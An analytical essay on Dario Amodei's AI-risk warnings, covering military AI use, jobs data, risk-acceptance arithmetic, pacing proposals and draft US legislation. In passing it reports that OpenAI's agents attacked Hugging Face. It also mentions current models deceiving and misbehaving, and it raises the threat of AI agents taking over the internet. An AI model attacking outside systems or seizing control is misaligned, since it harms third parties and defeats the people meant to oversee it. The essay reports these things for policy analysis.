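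A company refused, the press reported the refusal and a court ruled against the government. These are reasons for hope, because a dictatorship would probably have allowed none of them. But the refusal achieved worryingly little, because a government that can change suppliers doesn't need any particular company's consent. One company's principles can restrain a government only if its competitors share them or the law imposes them on everyone.

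The Pentagon asked for freedom to do anything lawful, which may have been mainly because it didn't want a supplier to set military policy. The dispute therefore isn't proof that it was planning mass surveillance. The dispute also provides almost no evidence about the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei considers the gravest threat of this kind.

AI has become part of ordinary warfare. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in late February, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings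 by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets a day is one about every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention. But requiring a human to make the final decision protects people only if that human has time to disagree. The worried reader would see this as how people could lose meaningful control of weapons without anyone choosing to give it up. The hopeful reader would reply that militaries killed civilians because of outdated intelligence long before AI, and that a military can slow down or check its information better. Neither would see one war as evidence of a permanent dictatorship, the part of this danger that could be existential.

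### Jobs and pay

Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030 is the easiest of his fears to compare with statistics. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, an Axios report from November 2026, attributed the government's upward revision of that figure partly to business investment in AI.

There was little sign of mass unemployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence in the International AI Safety Report suggested that overall employment might not fall, although demand for entry-level workers in creative jobs was declining. The International Report came out in February, so its evidence predates the year's largest improvements in AI.

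Productivity figures are more recent and show no sudden change either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the previous two years. If AI had been replacing workers on the scale Amodei fears, the increase should have been larger. For example, if entry-level office work made up a tenth of all hours worked and AI took over half of it in one year without reducing output, that alone would raise output per hour by about 5%.

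Workers' share of income looks worse. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

The workers' share of income can fall without anyone losing a job. If workers receive $50 of every $100 in income, and owners then earn an extra 80 cents while pay stays the same, the workers' share falls to 49.6%. Large profits at companies that sell AI or the chips for it could have that effect. A falling share therefore fits Amodei's worry about wealth collecting in few hands better than his forecast of job losses, though it can also have causes unrelated to AI.

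Some young people are already acting as if his forecast were right. Business Standard reported in October that undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs had fallen by more than 12% in a year. Press coverage connects the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. But enrollment reflects what students expect, and their expectations may come from the same warnings everyone else has read.

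A stable economy supports the hopeful reader's view that institutions adopt AI slowly and have time to adapt. It reassures the worried reader much less, because they may expect AI to become dangerous inside a few laboratories before most offices have reorganized around it. Employment could then look normal until shortly before a disaster. Even if Amodei's forecast about jobs comes true, neither reader would have to change their estimate much, because a society can recover from very high unemployment.

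## Whether anyone should build AI at those odds

Amodei agreed in June 2026 that a 25% chance of disaster is too high, and Anthropic has kept building AI. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks the company lowers the risk more than it raises it. His critics say he is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and that Anthropic speeds up the race to build AI and profits from it.

### Amodei's defense

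Amodei's argument starts from the claim that others will build powerful AI anyway. He wrote in November that when many companies and countries can build it, how they build it matters enormously. A company that stays out has little influence over how the others build it.

He then argues that a careful company at the front of the field can get its rivals to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices to compete for the same recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

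Amodei's third step is that he thinks dictatorships could build powerful AI first if democracies stopped, which might lead to the permanent tyranny he fears. Finally, he cites the benefits. He wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He therefore calls halting AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would persuade it.

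These steps support different conclusions. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason for some company in a democracy to lead, but that company could be OpenAI or Google. The benefits are a reason to build AI eventually, but not this fast. Every AI company can say that others would build it anyway. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Only the race to the top is a reason for Anthropic in particular to exist, so most of the company's case depends on it.

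### Risk with Anthropic and without it

Amodei's claim compares the real world with one in which nobody founded Anthropic, and its staff, customers and investors went to its rivals. Let *W* be the risk of disaster in that other world. Suppose Anthropic's research and example cut the risk by a fraction *s*, while the extra speed it adds to the race raises the risk by a fraction *a*. The risk with Anthropic is then

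*W* × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *a*).

With invented values of 28% for *W* and 20% for *s*, the two effects cancel when *a* is 25%. If *a* is only 10%, the risk with Anthropic is about 25% and the company has made the world safer, but if *a* is 40%, the risk is about 31% and it has made things worse. A 25% risk is therefore compatible with Anthropic being a great help or a serious mistake.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May, but the British government was also asking the leading companies for such policies that fall. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly committed to doing the same. But OpenAI had its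 own reasons to want outside evaluators by then, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if rivals do copy Anthropic's practices, that reduces the risk only if the practices work.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, because the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. As the company's founder, he is judging his own work, and he doesn't estimate how much faster AI has advanced because of Anthropic.

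Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which may provide a better test of its influence on rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If rivals continue at full speed, that would suggest that Anthropic has not been pushing them to go faster, but also that they don't follow its example. If they slow down too, Anthropic probably has a lot of influence, and its earlier releases probably sped them up. Amodei's defense depends on Anthropic having this influence, but it also makes the charge that Anthropic accelerates AI development more serious.

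### Other people's lives

When Jacob Coxon resigned, he complained that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. That complaint would still stand even if Amodei won this argument. Someone who joins an illegal street race to calm the other drivers down may make it safer, but the people on the sidewalk can still object that nobody asked for their consent.

Anthropic's employees and investors also have a different stake in the outcome, because they could become very rich if AI goes well. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction and may get much less in return. The farmer also has no vote in the United States, where voters can at least influence the companies through their government. A poll by the newsletter Transformer found that American voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

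Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. He could also reply that not building AI affects people without their consent too, including patients who would die of diseases it might have cured. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission either way. Governments usually deal with this by setting limits. For example, officials who answer to an elected government decide how safe a new reactor or airliner has to be, without a public vote on each one.

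### What aviation and nuclear power are allowed to risk

Real airplanes are far less likely to crash than the 25% chance Amodei discussed in June. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. At that rate, someone who flew once a day for thirty years would have about a 0.2% chance of being on a flight that had a fatal accident.

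Nuclear power provides a closer comparison because its accidents can harm people who never chose to be near a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks allow damage to a reactor's core about once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation about once in 100,000. The United States has about 94 working reactors. If each only just met the benchmarks, the chance over thirty years of at least one damaged core would be

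1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(94 × 30) ≈ 25%.

So the country tolerates, on paper, a 25% chance of a serious nuclear accident. It can do so because most such accidents would kill few people or none. When part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, nobody died as an immediate result. The same calculation gives about a 3% chance of a large early release of radioactive material.

A limit on each person's risk of death takes severity into account. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated one in 10,000 a year as the most risk that a large industrial plant may impose on any member of the public. Suppose that AI has a 4% chance of killing everyone over thirty years, as in the invented example where the total risk of disaster was 25%. Each person's risk would be about one in 740 a year, nearly 14 times the British limit, before counting any disaster that leaves survivors. Amodei calls the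 risk after good choices "very small". To meet the British limit, that would have to mean something like a less than 0.3% chance of AI killing any given person over those thirty years.

A defender of AI could object that a power station only makes electricity, which other plants can also make, while AI might end most disease. Regulators do accept more risk when the benefit is larger. For example, they allow a new drug for dying patients to be far more dangerous than a headache pill.

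### How much risk the benefits could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, worked out how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society uses it for *T* years, then switches it off permanently and keeps the wealth. Humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−0.01*T*), and incomes grow by a factor of e^(0.1*T*).

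The best value of *T* depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so call its value 6. Suppose first that every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. After *T* years, a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1*T*. Each further year of using AI adds 0.1 to that value but carries a 1% risk of losing all of it. Society should therefore continue until a year of life is worth 10, because 1% of 10 is 0.1. That takes 40 years, during which incomes rise about 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%.

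Now suppose that each doubling of income adds only half as much to the value of a year of life as the one before. That value still starts at 6, but no amount of money can raise it above 7. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of about 4%.

The first two columns of figures below follow Jones's model. The last column applies the same assumptions to a simpler gamble, in which people risk extinction once, at the start, and gain unlimited wealth if they survive.

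| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | Years of AI use | Total risk accepted | Highest single risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the one before | 40 | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 4% | 14% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 2% | 8% |

In the first row, a single 25% risk of extinction is worth taking if it makes everyone at least 7.4 times richer. In the other two rows, no amount of money is enough. Economists estimate how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer from how people save, work and insure themselves, but none of those choices involved an offer of 55 times their income. The first row also implies that people should accept a 99% chance of extinction for enough money, which is a good reason to doubt it at the extremes.

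These thresholds are for extinction alone. Someone in the second row who shared Amodei's 25% estimate but put the chance of extinction at only 4% might still accept the gamble for great wealth, if the other disasters weren't too bad.

Jones also shows that longer lives can justify far more risk than higher incomes can, because people would then be risking years of life to gain years of life. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, that people value each future year 1% less than the one before it, and that AI halves the death rate. Without AI, a person's future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of life at today's value. With AI, it is worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would reduce that to 50, so people who cared only about their own lives would accept any risk below 25%, even if their incomes didn't rise.

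This is the best argument for building AI at Amodei's odds, and it explains why he writes so much about disease. It leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. It also assumes that people must build AI now or never. Suppose they could spend ten years on safety and cut the risk from 25% to 5%. Some people would die during the wait, but the same calculation gives waiting a value of about 61 years, compared with 50 for building at once. Even people who want the cures for themselves should then prefer to wait.

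In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare outcomes ranging from extinction to great abundance. They conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off never building AI that can replace all human labor. Both papers treat humanity as one person weighing their own risks and rewards. If a few people get most of the wealth while everyone shares the danger, the acceptable risk is lower for most people than either paper suggests.

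### The plan to slow down

Amodei now wants to secure some of that extra time. In September he proposed three steps for what he calls "pacing", which means slowing gains in capability without halting them.

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
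2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone well. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two to study them would be useful.

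Many people in the industry already wanted something similar. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right."

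David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council on science and technology. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI didn't want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability.

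Sacks is right that each company could slow down alone, but the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline explains why few do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 25% if two companies race, 22% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. A company that slows down alone loses its lead and lowers the risk by three percentage points. If both slow down, the risk falls by 15 points and neither loses its place. Each might refuse to slow down alone but gladly slow down together. But competitors would have to agree to hold back their products, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. Sacks tells the companies to "agree" while objecting to the exemption that might make such an agreement legal.

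Product liability gives companies too little incentive to avoid very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 billion, and it has one-fiftieth of the incentive it should have. Liability works much better for ordinary harm, where the company can pay for the damage and someone survives to sue.

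Slowing down also seems to conflict with Amodei's argument about authoritarian states. His answer, quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), is to slow down at home while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, blocking its remote use of datacenters, and protecting American models from theft and copying. This can work for a while, but unless China slows down too, a slowdown longer than the American lead would give up that lead. The year or two he wants therefore probably depends on the third step, the hardest of the three.

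ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants much tighter restrictions than Amodei does. Responding to his June proposals, its researcher Alex Amadori objected that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment, and must do so worldwide. That objection is weaker against Amodei's later plans, which cover training and use inside companies, but Amodei still rejects a halt.

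### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, believes that Amodei means what he says, but he objects to letting Amodei design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because a government with the power to punish backs them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they have a reason to be gentle, but evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employee at the next desk earns will eventually apply for that employee's job. He expects a relationship like that between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that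 had approved its accounts.

Karpf's criticism of voluntary evaluation is strong, but he is less fair to Amodei's views as a whole when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. By June, Amodei wanted compulsory testing and wanted the government to have the power to block models. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company that defects can put everyone at risk.

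The remaining disagreement is about who writes the rules. In a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards from the government rather than from AI companies. Amodei can reasonably answer that legislators need advice from people who know how AI works, but they can take that advice without letting him draft the law.

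### Marketing, capture and the share sale

Critics usually charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, because a technology that might end the world must be worth a lot of money. The company's stock-market listing strengthened the charge. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei published his second essay on pacing. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

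Amodei's motives matter less here than what he does, and delaying the next model is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a warning. Anthropic postponed training from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted this. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the delay would have happened anyway. Still, the delay is harder to explain as marketing than an essay is, because it gives competitors an opening just after the company gained public shareholders who expect growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit, but they aren't legally required to choose the mission.

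A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company obtains rules that protect it from competitors. Amodei answers that the laws he supports exempt small companies. California's and New York's laws apply their main requirements to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports that startups dispute how much these exemptions help them.

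The critics got better evidence in October, when Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

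In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why safety advocates were angry. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgment of the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but would not require it to consider the harm of failing to block it. Evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would also have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks this could have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, though he praises the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research.

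The draft's rules were light, whereas in the usual story of regulatory capture a large company wants heavy rules that its small rivals can't afford. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from the Trump administration, which had punished the company and might do so again. That fear was reasonable after Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, but it also means that the company's interests had made its proposal less protective of the public, as Karpf had predicted a month earlier.

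Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and that the September ideas on pacing were too new to include. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because he thought a company's starting offer reveals what it would settle for.

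### From voluntary steps to law

Amodei's November essay asks for considerably more than the draft did. It proposes five principles for a federal law.

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test these models. The government can block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
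- Evaluators work inside every leading company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. This is nearly the opposite of the leaked draft. He may have changed his mind or responded to the backlash, but either way the proposal is better for safety.

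Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles on its own. Outside evaluators have started work there. The company has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve its successors. Amodei wants the industry to gain a year or two, and he describes the 14-day wait as a first step.

In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, all containing versions of what Amodei had asked for, though none is law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That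 description already looks too gloomy.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a bipartisan draft in June would have done so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
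|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its evaluators would work for the government, which answers Karpf's question about them. It goes beyond the principles by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

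Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that President Trump would veto any AI regulation they passed, and that they probably wouldn't have the votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor in the same field at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing voters' anger about AI in the midterm elections. The administration's actions also make a veto less certain. A White House accord has already endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators, and officials have given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

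Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, it might come too late for the dangers Amodei describes. The Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, at least a year after the point at which Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. On his timetable, little more than emergency orders, state laws and the companies' own promises would constrain AI companies during the most dangerous part of the wait.
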